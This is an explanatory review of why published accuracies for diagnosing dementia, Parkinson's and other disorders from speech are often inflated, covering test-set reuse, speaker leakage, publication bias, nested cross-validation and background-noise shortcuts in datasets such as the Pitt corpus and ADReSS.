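Suppose a team tries 20 models, each of which would correctly diagnose 75% of people in the long run. On 48 test cases, each model gets 36 right on average, with a standard deviation of 3. If the models' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will get about 41 right on average, or 86%.

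So the 41 correct answers in the earlier example could come from a model whose true accuracy is 75%. One such model has a 6% chance of scoring that high. If a team tests 20 of them, the chance that at least one does is 72%. The usual confidence interval doesn't account for picking the best scorer, because it assumes that the team chose its model before seeing any test results.

In practice, the effect is weaker because all 20 models are tested on the same 48 people. Most of the models may misclassify a patient with very mild symptoms, so their scores rise and fall together. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5, the expected best score is about 83%. A larger test set also reduces the effect. With 480 people and independent errors, the best of the 20 would score about 79%.

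But besides the model, teams choose which features to use, how to clean the recordings and where to set the threshold, and they often use earlier test results to guide the next attempt. *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science* (Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha, 2025) draws on theoretical work in which the error from reusing a test set this way grows in proportion to √(t/n), where t is the number of reuses and n is the sample size, so four times as many reuses would double the error.

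A careful team can inherit this problem from others. Berisha and colleagues (2022) point out that researchers implicitly reuse a dataset when they rely on earlier work that used it. If a team picks a method because it did well on ADReSS and then tests it on ADReSS, the test cases have already influenced the choice of method.

### Leakage from the test data

Leakage means that information about the test cases reaches the model during development. It is common well beyond medicine. Kapoor and Narayanan found reports of it in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers (*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, 2023).

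In speech research, the most obvious cause of inflated accuracy is having the same speaker in both the training and test data, since the model can simply match the voice. Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, measured this effect with 189 interviews from DAIC-WOZ, a widely used depression dataset. They cut the interviews into 6,545 segments, chose 38 speakers, and used half of those speakers' segments as the test set. They then built two training sets of 5,117 segments each. One excluded the 38 test speakers, while the other included 714 segments from the other half of their recordings.

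The researchers fine-tuned a wav2vec model (trained it further) on two training sets, one that included the test speakers and one that did not, and kept everything else the same, including the test set. The model's accuracy was 97.65% with the first training set and 58.74% with the second. Even 58.74% is only slightly better than the 54.76% that another of their models scored with both training sets, apparently by giving every segment the same label.

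Yeh and colleagues also checked whether the models could tell the 38 speakers apart. The fine-tuned wav2vec model, trained with overlapping speakers, identified the right person 91% of the time, compared with 2.6% by chance. Models that were poor at recognising speakers gained much less from the overlap. Adding a training method meant to suppress speaker identity reduced speaker recognition to 67%, but the model still scored 94.78% with overlapping speakers and only 62.36% without. The exact scores for new speakers are uncertain because the 714 test segments come from only 38 people and one random division of the data, but a gap of almost 40 points is far too large to be due to chance.

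Parkinson's datasets have the same weakness. Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026), in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, reanalysed a popular set of 195 voice recordings from 32 people, eight of them healthy. The AUC was 0.892 when they split the data by recording, which allowed the same person's recordings into both the training and test sets, and 0.780 when they kept each person's recordings together. The two analyses also weighted the patient and control groups differently, so the repeated speakers may not account for the whole drop.

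A second dataset contained about 140 recordings from each of 42 people with Parkinson's, and the task was to predict how severe their symptoms were. Datta and Miranda Soberanis changed only how they divided the data between training and testing. When they divided it by recording, the model explained about 10% of the variation in severity. It did slightly worse than guessing the average severity for everyone when they kept each person's recordings together. The dataset has 5,875 recordings, but only 42 people from whom a model can learn how patients differ.

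The Pitt corpus carries the same risk because it has about two recordings per speaker on average. Suppose a team randomly puts 80% of the recordings in the training set. If a test recording comes from someone with one other recording, there is about an 80% chance that the model has trained on that person.

The fix is simple, but a 2026 review, *Improving the Clinical Generalizability of Machine Learning-Based Alzheimer's Disease Detection Across Domains*, found that speech studies rarely report how they kept participants separate. Several report very high accuracy on a single dataset and mention no safeguard. Some of these teams may have divided their data correctly, but readers can't check.

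### Choosing features too early

Leakage can also occur when no speaker appears twice. Many teams start with thousands of features and keep the few that differ most between patients and controls. If they choose the features before setting aside the test cases, the diagnoses of those cases influence which features the model uses.

If all 6,373 ComParE features were random noise, about 64 of them would still differ between the groups at the 1% significance level. A team that selects features using the full dataset picks ones that happen to separate the test cases as well as the training cases. The model then appears to do well on the test, although those features would be useless for diagnosing anyone else.

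The largest inflation comes from a study of blood samples rather than speech. Datta and Miranda Soberanis used 22,277 gene activity measurements from each of 59 people, 40 of whom had Parkinson's. Selecting features within the training data gave an AUC of 0.711. Selecting them on the full dataset, including the test cases, inflated it to a nearly perfect 0.998. The team also tried keeping the measurements that varied most from person to person, without looking at the diagnoses. Doing this before splitting the data had no effect on the score, which shows that the inflation came from using the test cases' diagnoses to select features.

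Such problems can make a model worse as well as make it look better. In *Has machine learning over-promised in healthcare?*, Ge, Lueck and colleagues (2023) studied two datasets in which people with and without Parkinson's hold a vowel. They identified three "inflationary effects", properties of a dataset that let a model reach a low training error without learning the task. Removing each one lowered accuracy, and removing all three lowered measured performance by up to 30%. Yet the corrected models did better on a more realistic test set, because training no longer favoured easy cues over signs of the disease.

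### What reaches publication

Even if every team tested its models correctly, published accuracies could still be too high. Suppose many teams develop models with a true accuracy of 75%, and journals accept only scores of at least 80%. With 48 test cases, about one team in five would reach 80% by luck, and these teams' published accuracies would average 84%. With 480 test cases, fewer than one team in 100 would reach 80%.

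Journals probably accept lower scores from large studies because reviewers trust those studies more. Small studies are then published mainly when chance has raised their scores, while large ones are published with realistic scores, so accuracy seems to fall as datasets grow.

Researchers can rarely observe this selection directly, but published results can show signs of it. *Using Machine Learning and Structural Neuroimaging to Detect First Episode Psychosis* reports that brain-scan studies of schizophrenia and early psychosis also have lower accuracy in larger samples, with correlations of −0.41 and −0.59. If publication didn't depend on the result, the scores of small studies should scatter evenly around the average, but their scatter was significantly lopsided. This is consistent with low scores going unpublished, although differences between the patients in small and large studies can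 produce a similar pattern.

### Estimating the real accuracy

Saidi and colleagues tried to work backwards from the published scores to the accuracy that researchers could realistically expect. They assume that a team working with n people obtains this accuracy:

observed accuracy = A + αn^β + w

A is the accuracy the field would reach with unlimited data. The term αn^β is negative and shrinks toward zero as n grows. It represents the accuracy lost from having too little training data. The last term, w, is random. Its average is ζ/√n, which represents overfitting to the test cases, and its standard deviation is c/√n, which represents luck. Teams publish their result only if it exceeds a threshold that depends on n.

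In one of the paper's simulated examples, the best possible accuracy is 78%. With 50 people, the true average accuracy is about 72%, but overfitting raises the measured average to 78%, and luck moves individual results by about seven points in either direction. The publication threshold then removes the low results. With 1,000 people, the true average is 77%, overfitting adds just over one point, and luck moves results by less than two.

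Saidi and colleagues first checked whether their method could recover a known answer. In one simulation, 20 imaginary teams selected features on the full dataset and reported only their high scores. From those inflated scores alone, the method estimated a learning curve (accuracy plotted against sample size) close to the true one.

They then applied it to published studies. The supplement to the 2024 preprint of the paper gives the estimated limits for speech:

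| Task | Estimated limit with unlimited data | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease or healthy | 79% | 75–83% |
| Other cognitive impairment or healthy | 76% | 71–86% |

Most of the published accuracies for diagnosing Alzheimer's from speech were above the corrected curve's confidence band. An accuracy of 95% from a few dozen speakers is therefore much more likely to be inflated than to be a breakthrough.

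The estimated limit describes the average method in studies published up to about 2020, so a better method could exceed it. Saidi and colleagues also attribute the whole decline to overfitting and publication bias, so their correction would be wrong if larger studies included patients who were harder to diagnose. They also had to discard some of the lowest published scores as outliers, because their model assumes a sharp publication threshold.

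Large studies give mixed support for Saidi and colleagues' estimates of the accuracy limit. For diagnosing Alzheimer's from brain scans, they estimated a limit of 88%, and a study with 85,721 samples reported 91%, which is within the confidence interval. For autism, they estimated 87%, but a study of 1,026 people achieved only 75%. They suggest that the autism study could have used a better model, but their method may also not have corrected enough. They had no comparable large study for speech.

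### Nested cross-validation

The standard remedy for overfitting to the test cases is nested cross-validation, which keeps every choice about the model away from the people who provide its score. With 156 speakers, it works as follows:

1. Divide the speakers into ten groups of 15 or 16, keeping all recordings of one person in the same group.
2. Set one group aside for testing.
3. Divide the remaining 140 or so speakers into ten inner groups. For each candidate combination of features and settings, train on nine inner groups and score on the tenth, until each inner group has served once.
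4. Choose the combination with the best average score.
5. Retrain the model with that combination on all 140 speakers, and score it once on the test group.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with each of the other groups as the test group, and average the ten scores.

Any other step that learns from the data, such as rescaling the features, must also use only the training groups. *Continuous-Speech Parkinson's Disease Detection Using Acoustic and Inharmonicity Features* (2026) applied the same principle in a simpler form. It kept training and test speakers separate and used a fifth of the training speakers to choose the model and its threshold, without using the test group.

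Each of the ten rounds may produce a different set of features, so the average score measures the whole procedure, including feature selection, rather than any single model. Ghasemzadeh and colleagues chose the set that came up most often across the rounds.

In one simulation, every feature was random, so the true accuracy was 50%. The software picked the best two of 20 features for classifying 50 patients and 50 controls. When it picked them using the same single test set that produced the score, one run in 20 scored above 76.7%. With nested cross-validation, one run in 20 scored above 62%. So even when a model is tested correctly, 60% accuracy in a study of 100 people is weak evidence that it has learned anything.

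### How many speakers are enough?

Ghasemzadeh and colleagues also calculated how many people a study needs. The number depends mostly on how much patients and controls differ on the useful features, measured as Cohen's d (the difference between the group averages in standard deviations). In the examples below, two useful features each have a d of 0.6, a moderate difference.

| Goal | Features to choose from | Method | People needed |
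|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of showing that the model beats random features | 20 | Nested cross-validation | 200 |
| Same | 20 | One fixed test set, separate from the data used to choose features | 400 |
| 95% chance of finding both useful features | 10 | Nested cross-validation | 430 |
| Same | 40 | Nested cross-validation | 684 |

Half of the people in each case are patients. Weaker features require many more people. Lowering d from 0.6 to 0.4 roughly doubles the number needed to beat random features, according to the formula that Ghasemzadeh and colleagues fitted to their simulations.

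ADReSS has 156 people, fewer than any number in the table, and studies using it often start with far more than 40 features. Having so few people and so many features is a particular problem for studies meant to identify which aspects of speech change in dementia. In another simulation, with stronger features and 200 people, choosing features on a single test set found both useful features about 20% of the time, compared with 80% for nested cross-validation. If two small studies reach different conclusions about whether pauses or vocabulary matter more, both may have picked the wrong features.

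The calculations assume that features are independent and that the useful ones are equally strong. Real speech features overlap a lot, and large neural networks have many more settings to choose, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

For studies with only tens of speakers, Berisha and colleagues (2022) recommend building reliable measures of specific behaviours, such as talking around a word that won't come to mind, instead of training a model to predict a broad diagnosis. Researchers can check such a measure against the recording, without a clinician's diagnosis, and can develop much of it on healthy speakers. A later diagnostic model would need only a few well-tested features instead of thousands.

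### What correct testing cannot fix

Even with nested cross-validation, scores from a small dataset still vary a lot from sample to sample. Published scores can also still be too high if a team runs the whole procedure several times and reports only the best result, or if journals reject papers with low scores.

No way of dividing a dataset can reveal a bias that the whole dataset shares. If a clinic recorded its patients in one room and its controls in another, every training and test group contains that difference, and a model that recognises the room will get an excellent score in nested cross-validation. Adding speakers from the same clinic would only narrow the confidence interval around the inflated score. The correction by Saidi and colleagues doesn't help either, because they assume that inflation shrinks as datasets grow, and this kind does not. To find the bias, researchers have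 to examine the recordings or test the model on data that someone else collected.

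## Can a model tell patients from healthy speakers without hearing them speak?

A model trained only on the silent parts of the original Pitt corpus recordings distinguished patients from healthy speakers with 98.9% accuracy. It almost certainly used background noise, which a model trained on the full audio can also use.

### How a shortcut forms

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in one dataset but has nothing to do with the illness, such as the hum of a particular room. Researchers call relying on a shortcut the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unconscious body language.

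Rooms differ in their background sound, and microphones differ in the hiss they add. If a team records patients in a hospital and controls at a university, or records the controls two years later on a new machine, these differences correlate with the diagnosis. Acoustic features are computed from the whole signal, so they capture this noise along with the voice. *Comparator Loss* (2025) acknowledges this flaw in a commercial voice-banking dataset, where the healthy speakers' recording conditions differ from those of the customers with illnesses that affect speech.

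If a clinic records 95% of its patients in room A and 95% of its controls in room B, a model that recognises the room is right 95% of the time. One that recognises signs of illness might be right only 80% of the time. Training favours whatever reduces errors most, so the model learns to recognise the room. It also scores about 95% on a held-out split, because the rooms follow the same pattern there. At a clinic with only one room, it would give everyone the same diagnosis.

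*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The two shapes tended to appear in different parts of the picture, and the network learned to classify them by position. Only a test on pictures that break the link between shape and position can show which one the network uses, because either rule would do well on pictures like those in the training set.

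Amiri and Kodrasi (2024), in *Suppressing Noise Disparity in Training Data for Automatic Pathological Speech Detection*, created such a shortcut on purpose. They took clean Spanish recordings of 50 people with Parkinson's disease and 50 healthy people, and added a different background noise to each group. In one version, for example, one group got kitchen noise and the other got living-room noise. The noise was faint, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels (dB):

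signal-to-noise ratio = 10 × log₁₀(speech power / noise power)

At 20 dB, the speech has 100 times the power of the noise. A neural network trained on these recordings was 99.9% accurate on new speakers with the same noise, but only 54.1% accurate on clean speech, where guessing would give 50%. Even at 40 dB, with speech 10,000 times as powerful as the noise, the network was 84.8% accurate with the noise and 77.2% without it.

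The shortcut also kept the network from learning about the disease. When Amiri and Kodrasi mixed each group's noise into the other group's recordings, noise no longer predicted the diagnosis. Accuracy on clean speech then rose from 54.1% to 68.3%, with the same speakers and the same kind of network.

### The silent parts of the Pitt corpus

In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) used timestamps in the Pitt transcripts to separate the participant's speech, the interviewer's speech and the silence. They joined all the silent stretches of a recording into one clip and labelled it with the participant's diagnosis. They used one recording per person, so no speaker appeared in both the training and test data.

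The researchers then fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 on the first 35 seconds of each clip and scored it with five-fold cross-validation. For comparison, they did the same with Mandarin recordings from a Shanghai hospital, where patients and controls had described the same picture. Finally, they repeated everything after cleaning the audio with software that estimates the steady background noise in each frequency band and mutes sounds below that level. They also adjusted all recordings to the same peak volume.

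| Audio given to the model | Pitt, original | Pitt, cleaned | Mandarin, original | Mandarin, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recording | 97.2% | 82.0% | 81.0% | 80.7% |
| Participant's speech | 90.3% | 77.4% | 73.5% | 74.8% |
| Silence | 98.9% | 63.1% | 57.3% | 58.8% |

An accuracy of 98.9% on the 260 silent Pitt clips means about three mistakes. Liu and colleagues also tried ordinary classifiers on the ComParE features of the silence. These were 80% to 88% accurate on Pitt and 49% to 56% on the Mandarin recordings, so the effect does not depend on wav2vec.

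The Mandarin result is close to what guessing would give. Controls make up 59% of that collection, so a model that labels everyone healthy would be right about 59% of the time. But the silence test used only 65 Mandarin recordings, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 69%, so the test could have missed a weak shortcut in that dataset.

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a model only on participants' speech, then tested whether it could guess each participant's diagnosis from the interviewer's speech. It was 83.1% accurate on Pitt and 64.1% on the Mandarin recordings. The interviewers did not have dementia, so the model probably recognised the sound of the room or equipment. Interviewers may also talk differently to impaired people, but this would not easily explain such a large difference between the two datasets. The paper does not specify whether the interviewers'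 clips came only from recordings held out of training. If some came from training recordings, the model may have recognised individual recordings rather than illness, which would inflate the 83.1%.

Cleaning the Pitt recordings lowered silence-only accuracy to 63.1%. The recordings used came from 168 patients and 99 controls, so labelling everyone as a patient would give about the same score. Accuracy on full recordings fell by 15 points, to 82%. On the Mandarin recordings, cleaning changed the full-recording score by only 0.3 points, so it does not seem to remove much evidence of illness. The 15-point drop on Pitt was therefore probably due to recording conditions. The remaining 82% could still partly reflect cues that this cleaning does not remove, and a normal-looking score does not mean that a model trained on cleaned audio will work elsewhere.

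### Which Pitt results are affected?

Many published results could be affected. Sun and colleagues note that DementiaBank distributes both the original Pitt recordings and a noise-reduced version, and that studies often don't specify which they used. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier model that reached 94.2% accuracy from the sound of the original recordings. Four audio-only models scored between 73% and 79% on ADReSS and ADReSSo, which use noise-reduced recordings. The difference is consistent with the earlier model using background noise as a shortcut, but the two benchmarks also match the groups for age and sex, which removes other easy cues.

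The benchmarks differ in how much background noise remains. Sun and colleagues measured this with software that gives cleaner recordings higher scores. The original Pitt recordings scored 2.73, ADReSS-M 2.70, ADReSSo 3.18 and ADReSS 3.59. In the silence test by Liu and colleagues, accuracy was 56.7% on ADReSS, which is compatible with guessing, and 61.3% on ADReSSo. With 235 recordings split almost evenly between the groups, 61.3% is unlikely to be pure luck, so the silence in ADReSSo probably still contains some information about the diagnosis. These studies include no silence test on ADReSS-M, but it consists of uncleaned Pitt audio and probably has the same shortcut.

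Sampling rate is another cue. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*, found that seven Cookie Theft recordings, all from people with dementia or MCI, have a sampling rate of 8 kHz, while all the others have 44.1 kHz. A recording can only contain frequencies up to half its sampling rate, so these seven contain nothing above 4 kHz. Converting every file to 16 kHz, as speech models usually require, does not remove the cue, because the band between 4 and 8 kHz stays empty in these seven and contains sound in the others.

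A model could learn that a recording with an empty upper band always comes from an impaired person. Only seven of the more than 500 recordings have this cue, so it cannot account for 98.9% accuracy, but it could add a percentage point to a score. Zhao and colleagues left those seven recordings out of their evaluation. Anyone can find such a cue in minutes by listing the files' technical properties next to the diagnoses.

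### Silence in datasets for other disorders

Two years before the Pitt finding, *On using the UA-Speech and TORGO databases* (Schu, Janbakhshi and Kodrasi, 2022) reported the same problem for dysarthria, which is slurred or weak speech caused by poor control of the speech muscles. Many researchers had tested dysarthria detectors on UA-Speech and TORGO, although both databases were meant for speech recognition, where varied recording conditions can be useful.

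Schu and colleagues estimated an average signal-to-noise ratio of 3.7 dB for the controls in UA-Speech and −7.6 dB for the patients. In TORGO, the figures were 2.1 and −4.0 dB. Quiet speech lowers this ratio, as background noise does, so part of the difference could come from the illness. To find out whether models could use the background to tell patients from controls, the team trained seven kinds of classifier on either the speech or the gaps between words, and tested each on speakers left out of its training.

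On UA-Speech, six of the seven methods were between 84.5% and 100% accurate using only the gaps. One standard classifier was 100% accurate on the gaps but 81% on the speech. On TORGO, the best model was 100% accurate on the gaps and 71.1% on the speech. Both groups of speakers are small (28 in UA-Speech and about half as many in TORGO), but the pattern held for most methods.

*All I Hear is Noise?* (Jouaiti and Ma, 2026) extended the test to five datasets. Four are for detecting a disorder: depression (DAIC-WOZ, in an extended version with 275 interviews), dysarthria (TORGO) and Parkinson's disease (NeuroVoz and MDVR-KCL). The fifth, UCLASS, contains only people who stutter, so the models had to predict where each recording was made. Jouaiti and Ma trained on about 80% of the speakers and tested on the rest, using the ComParE feature set, the smaller eGeMAPS set and wav2vec embeddings. The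 table gives weighted F1 scores on the original audio, first for the full recording and then for silence.

| Dataset | Speakers | ComParE | eGeMAPS | wav2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | 15 | 0.72 / 0.82 | 0.82 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.90 |
| DAIC-WOZ | 275 | 0.66 / 0.67 | 0.75 / 0.66 | 0.74 / 0.74 |
| NeuroVoz | 112 | 0.72 / 0.71 | 0.69 / 0.68 | 0.75 / 0.65 |
| MDVR-KCL | 37 | 0.87 / 0.52 | 0.74 / 0.59 | 0.74 / 0.46 |
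| UCLASS (recording site) | 128 | 0.76 / 0.83 | 0.68 / 0.71 | 0.85 / 0.89 |

Jouaiti and Ma conclude that models given only the silence in recordings often do as well as models given the full recordings, so the models may be relying on cues other than the disorder. They add that their study doesn't identify these cues or show that they account for all of the models' performance. Their conclusion also fits some of the datasets much better than others.

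On MDVR-KCL, by contrast, models given only the silent gaps scored between 0.46 and 0.59, about what guessing would give, while models given full recordings scored between 0.74 and 0.87. The latter must have used something in the speech that is missing from the gaps, which could well be the effects of Parkinson's disease. After noise reduction, the score for silence rose to 0.87 with the ComParE feature set but stayed at 0.60 and 0.54 with the other two. A single high score like this means little, because testing on a fifth of the 37 speakers covers only about seven people.

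The depression scores are hard to interpret because 76% of the participants are not depressed. A model that always predicts "not depressed" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.76 for that group, giving an F1 of 0.86. Its F1 for the depressed group is zero, so its weighted F1 is 0.76 × 0.86, or about 0.66. Both ComParE models and the eGeMAPS model for silence scored almost exactly that. The simplest explanation for ComParE's matching scores on silence and full audio is that neither model learned anything useful. The wav2vec models did slightly better, at 0.74, but with about 55 people in the test set, the difference could be luck.

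The TORGO test set contains about three people. One person's recordings could account for the gap between 0.82 and 0.90, so this experiment alone would be weak evidence. But it agrees with the earlier study, which used every TORGO speaker as a test case. Jouaiti and Ma also found that loudness measures influenced their full-audio model most. Equalising the loudness did not remove the shortcut, as a model using only the silence still scored 0.92.

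NeuroVoz has nearly equal groups, so its scores of 0.65 to 0.71 for silence are more informative, even with only about 22 test speakers. They are also surprising, because its creators report recording everyone in the same room with the same equipment. The "silence" may contain some speech, which would partly explain the scores. The software counted a moment as speech only if its confidence was at least 80%, so it could have classed faint or slurred sounds, which are common in Parkinson's disease, as silence.

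Noise reduction lowered the NeuroVoz silence scores to between 0.48 and 0.62, but barely changed the full-recording scores, which stayed around 0.7. The background noise apparently contained information about the diagnosis that the full-recording models did not rely on. On Pitt, by contrast, removing the noise lowered the full-recording model's score by 15 points.

Models can recognise the recording site of UCLASS audio from silence, with an F1 of up to 0.89. The models weren't diagnosing stuttering, so the result doesn't show that any stuttering detector is biased. But if someone combined patients from one of these sites with controls from another, a model could tell the two groups apart by recording site.

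### Real pauses and the noise inside them

A silent stretch of a recording shows when and how long the person paused, and what the microphone picked up meanwhile. The pauses can be a genuine sign of illness. According to *Assessment of Language Impairments Towards Identifying Markers for Early Diagnosis*, a 2026 review, 15 of the included studies support pauses as a marker of cognitive decline.

*Automated pause analysis of connected speech from story recall* (Hale, He and colleagues, 2025) compared 25 people with mild cognitive impairment (MCI) and 25 healthy people matched for age, sex, race and education. Participants retold a story, and the researchers removed noise from the recordings, then measured all pauses longer than 80 milliseconds. The MCI group's pauses were longer and took up a larger share of the recording. The differences were moderate, and with 50 people they only just reached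 statistical significance.

Timing alone does not predict a diagnosis very well. In *Efficient Pause Extraction and Encode Strategy for Alzheimer's Disease Detection* (2023), Liu, Fu and colleagues reduced each recording to a string of ones and zeros, with a one for every 30 milliseconds of voice and a zero for every 30 milliseconds without. The string keeps the rhythm of speech and pauses but no sound. The best classifier was 65.4% accurate on ADReSS and 65.6% on ADReSSo. Loud background noise could still affect these results, because the software may mistake it for a voice.

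*Transcript-Free Lightweight Detection of Alzheimer's Disease from Spontaneous Speech* (Gholijani Farahani and Bastanfard, 2026) also reports longer pauses in the Alzheimer's group across 176 Pitt recordings. Yet its classifier, which used 13 pause measures and 86 other acoustic features, had an average AUC of only 0.674 over 30 random divisions of the speakers. The pause lengths of patients and controls overlap too much to identify individuals reliably.

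Pause timing can't plausibly explain 98.9% accuracy on Pitt. Joining the silent stretches together had already removed most of the timing. The model may still have been able to detect the total amount of silence, since Pitt recordings average 70 seconds and probably few contain a full 35 seconds of silence. But noise reduction lowered accuracy to about chance without changing how long the silences last.

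### Using silence to audit a dataset

A team can test its own data in much the same way before training a diagnostic model:

1. Compare file format, sampling rate, volume, recording date and site between patients and controls.
2. Cut out everyone's speech, including the interviewer's, along with a short margin on either side to catch breaths and trailing sounds. Listen to a sample of what remains.
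3. Take the same amount of silence from each person, so that its length gives nothing away.
4. Train new models on the silence, keeping each speaker in either the training or the test data. Include at least one type of model that is sensitive to noise.
5. Report UAR with a confidence interval, and compare it with 0.5.
6. Separately, train a model on a string of ones and zeros that records only when the person spoke.

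If the models in step 4 succeed, something other than speech predicts the diagnosis, so high scores from full recordings in that dataset are not reliable evidence that a model detects illness. If only the model in step 6 succeeds, it may be using real pauses. Neither result shows which cues a particular full-audio model uses. To estimate how much that model's score depends on background noise, the team can mix each group's noise into the other group's recordings, as Amiri and Kodrasi did, then retrain the model and see how far the score drops.

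A model can fail to predict the diagnosis from silence even when the dataset contains a shortcut that another model would detect. On the gaps between speech in UA-Speech, Schu and colleagues got only 58.3% accuracy from an unchanged wav2vec model, but 97.6% after fine-tuning it on the same data. The wav2vec developers had trained it on a large amount of noisy speech, which probably made it less sensitive to background sound. On TORGO, even the fine-tuned version scored only 57.8%, although simpler classifiers detected the shortcut easily. With 40 people, a model that is guessing will often score anywhere between 35% and 65%, so a modest shortcut would also be hard to distinguish from chance.

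Other cues are audible only while someone is talking. A room adds echo to the voice, and a microphone that weakens high frequencies changes the sound of every word. An age difference between the groups would also affect the voice but not the silence.

Noise reduction can make a dataset pass a silence test even though recording differences remain, because it mutes the gaps but also alters the speech. *Exploring In-Context Learning Capabilities of ChatGPT for Pathological Speech Detection* (2025) warns that the noise-reduced release of UA-Speech still contains differences unrelated to illness, since the software distorts a recording in ways that depend on its original noise. The patients' recordings were originally noisier, so their speech may now be distorted differently from the controls' speech.

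## Does cleaning the audio or balancing the groups fix the bias?

To reduce the Pitt corpus's biases, the organisers of ADReSS and ADReSSo matched patients and controls by age and sex and removed background noise. Matching can remove the age cue, but it discards much of the data. Noise removal is less dependable because it can leave traces of noise in the speech and sometimes deletes speech.

### Why the groups needed matching

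Dementia becomes more common with age, and the Pitt patients are older than the controls. According to the age table that Sun and colleagues compiled, 118 of the 309 dementia recordings come from people aged 75 or over, compared with only 20 of the 243 control recordings. Ignoring speech and classifying everyone aged 70 or over as having dementia would be right for 354 of the 552 recordings, or 64%, compared with 56% for classifying everyone as having dementia.

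Age is a risk factor for dementia, so a doctor has good reason to consider it. But the doctor already knows the patient's age, and a speech model is useful only if it provides information beyond that. Sex needed much less correction, since women made 61% of the dementia recordings and 63% of the control recordings.

For ADReSS, Luz and colleagues chose equal numbers of patients and controls for each sex in each five-year age band, so the smaller group limits how many recordings can be used. For women aged 75 to 79, the Pitt corpus has 45 dementia recordings but only nine control recordings, so at least 36 dementia recordings must be left out. Across all the bands, exact matching can keep at most 378 of the 552 recordings. ADReSS has only 156, partly because it also includes only one recording per person.

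Matching also removes most of the oldest patients. Nobody in ADReSS is 80 or over, and only seven of its 78 patients are 75 or over, so the training data includes speech from very few people at the ages when dementia is most common.

ADReSSo uses a looser matching method. Luz and colleagues estimated how likely a person of a given age and sex was to be a patient, then matched people with similar estimates. They report almost no difference in average age after matching. But the table by Sun and colleagues lists 34 dementia recordings and nine control recordings from people aged 75 to 80 in ADReSSo, and the age-70 rule still correctly classifies 142 of the 237 recordings (60%). The two accounts conflict, unless the teams took people's ages from different visits.

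Matching by age and sex leaves other differences in place. In *Multilingual Alzheimer's Dementia Recognition through Spontaneous Speech* (Luz, Haider and colleagues, 2023), the organisers of ADReSS-M say they did not adjust for education because it correlates with age and sex. That argument is weak because matching removes only the part of the education gap that age and sex account for. Two 70-year-old women can have very different schooling and vocabularies.

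Equal groups don't guarantee equal performance either. Sheng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Confounding in Speech-Based Dementia Detection through Weight Masking*, trained BERT on Pitt transcripts and scored it separately for men and women using the area under the precision-recall curve, which, like the AUC, covers all thresholds. The gap between the sexes grew from 0.055 on the original data to 0.068 after they balanced the groups by discarding transcripts. In a collection of recorded conversations, balancing narrowed the gap from 0.152 to 0.102.

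### What noise removal leaves behind

The cleaning in ADReSS and ADReSSo removes steady sounds such as hum and evens out the volume. In the test by Liu and colleagues, similar cleaning removed most of the diagnostic signal from the Pitt silences, but other teams' results are less encouraging.

In *The Unreliability of Acoustic Systems in Alzheimer's Speech Datasets*, Gauder, Riera and colleagues (2024) compared the original audio of 158 ADReSSo recordings with the organisers' cleaned version and two versions they cleaned themselves. They trained models on only the parts without speech. The average AUC reached 0.66, and no cleaning method consistently lowered it. With wav2vec embeddings, noise reduction raised it.

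One possible cue is the file format. Sixteen of the 77 controls have mp3 files with a constant bit rate, while every other file has a variable one. A model that identified those 16 and scored everyone else at random would have an AUC of about 0.60. However, the clearest trace of the bit rate lies above 14 kHz, and the team removed those frequencies by converting the files to a 16 kHz sampling rate.

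On the original audio, these models did little better than chance, which is hard to reconcile with the 98.9% accuracy that Liu and colleagues got from the Pitt silences. Different methods may explain much of the gap. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned wav2vec, while Gauder and colleagues left it unchanged. Gauder and colleagues also seem to have rescaled each recording's features to the same average and spread, which would erase a constant hiss.

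Gauder and colleagues repeated the test on recordings of 39 Spanish speakers from a clinic in Chile, and the AUC for non-speech reached 0.75. Noise reduction alone did not help, but evening out the loudness before reducing the noise brought the AUC close to chance. The same combination had not reliably helped on ADReSSo, so a team can't assume that a cleaning method that worked on someone else's data will work on its own.

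Even when cleaning makes the silence uninformative, the speech can still reveal where someone recorded it. In the test that Jouaiti and Ma ran on the UCLASS stuttering recordings, models had these weighted F1 scores for recognising the site before and after noise reduction:

| Features | Silence, original | Silence, cleaned | Full recording, original | Full recording, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
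| ComParE | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| eGeMAPS | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| wav2vec | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Cleaning the audio made it harder to identify the recording site from silence, but no harder from full recordings. Differences between speakers may partly explain why full recordings could still be matched to a site, since the sites recorded different people and the collection includes both children and adults.

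Reverberation is another cue that can survive cleaning, because noise reduction does not remove it. Kopar, Koudounas and colleagues (2026) measured it in ADReSSo in *Beyond Decodability*. Average scores differed significantly between patients (8.1) and controls (5.9) in the training set, but not in the test set.

Background noise levels did not differ significantly between the groups, but when Kopar and colleagues added noise to the recordings, up to 51% of the models' diagnoses changed. That maximum comes from the first layer of the speech model, which was not the best layer for diagnosis. Still, a model trained on equally noisy groups can fail in a noisier clinic.

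### How cleaning can create a new shortcut

Because noise reduction distorts speech in ways that depend on the original noise, the distortions themselves could become a shortcut.

In *Multiclass Speech Classification Under Noise Disparity* (2026), Amiri, Biswas and colleagues tested this with emotions instead of illnesses. They took 5,531 clips of angry, sad, happy or neutral speech and gave each emotion its own background noise, such as a kitchen or a cafeteria. The speech had 100 times the power of the noise. They then trained wav2vec-based models on the noisy clips, on clips cleaned by two modern programs, and on clips with the other emotions' noises mixed in. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

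| Training clips | Accuracy on test clips with the same link between noise and emotion | Accuracy on clean speech |
|---|---|---|
| Clean speech | Not tested | 59.3% |
| Noisy | 82.5% | 44.2% |
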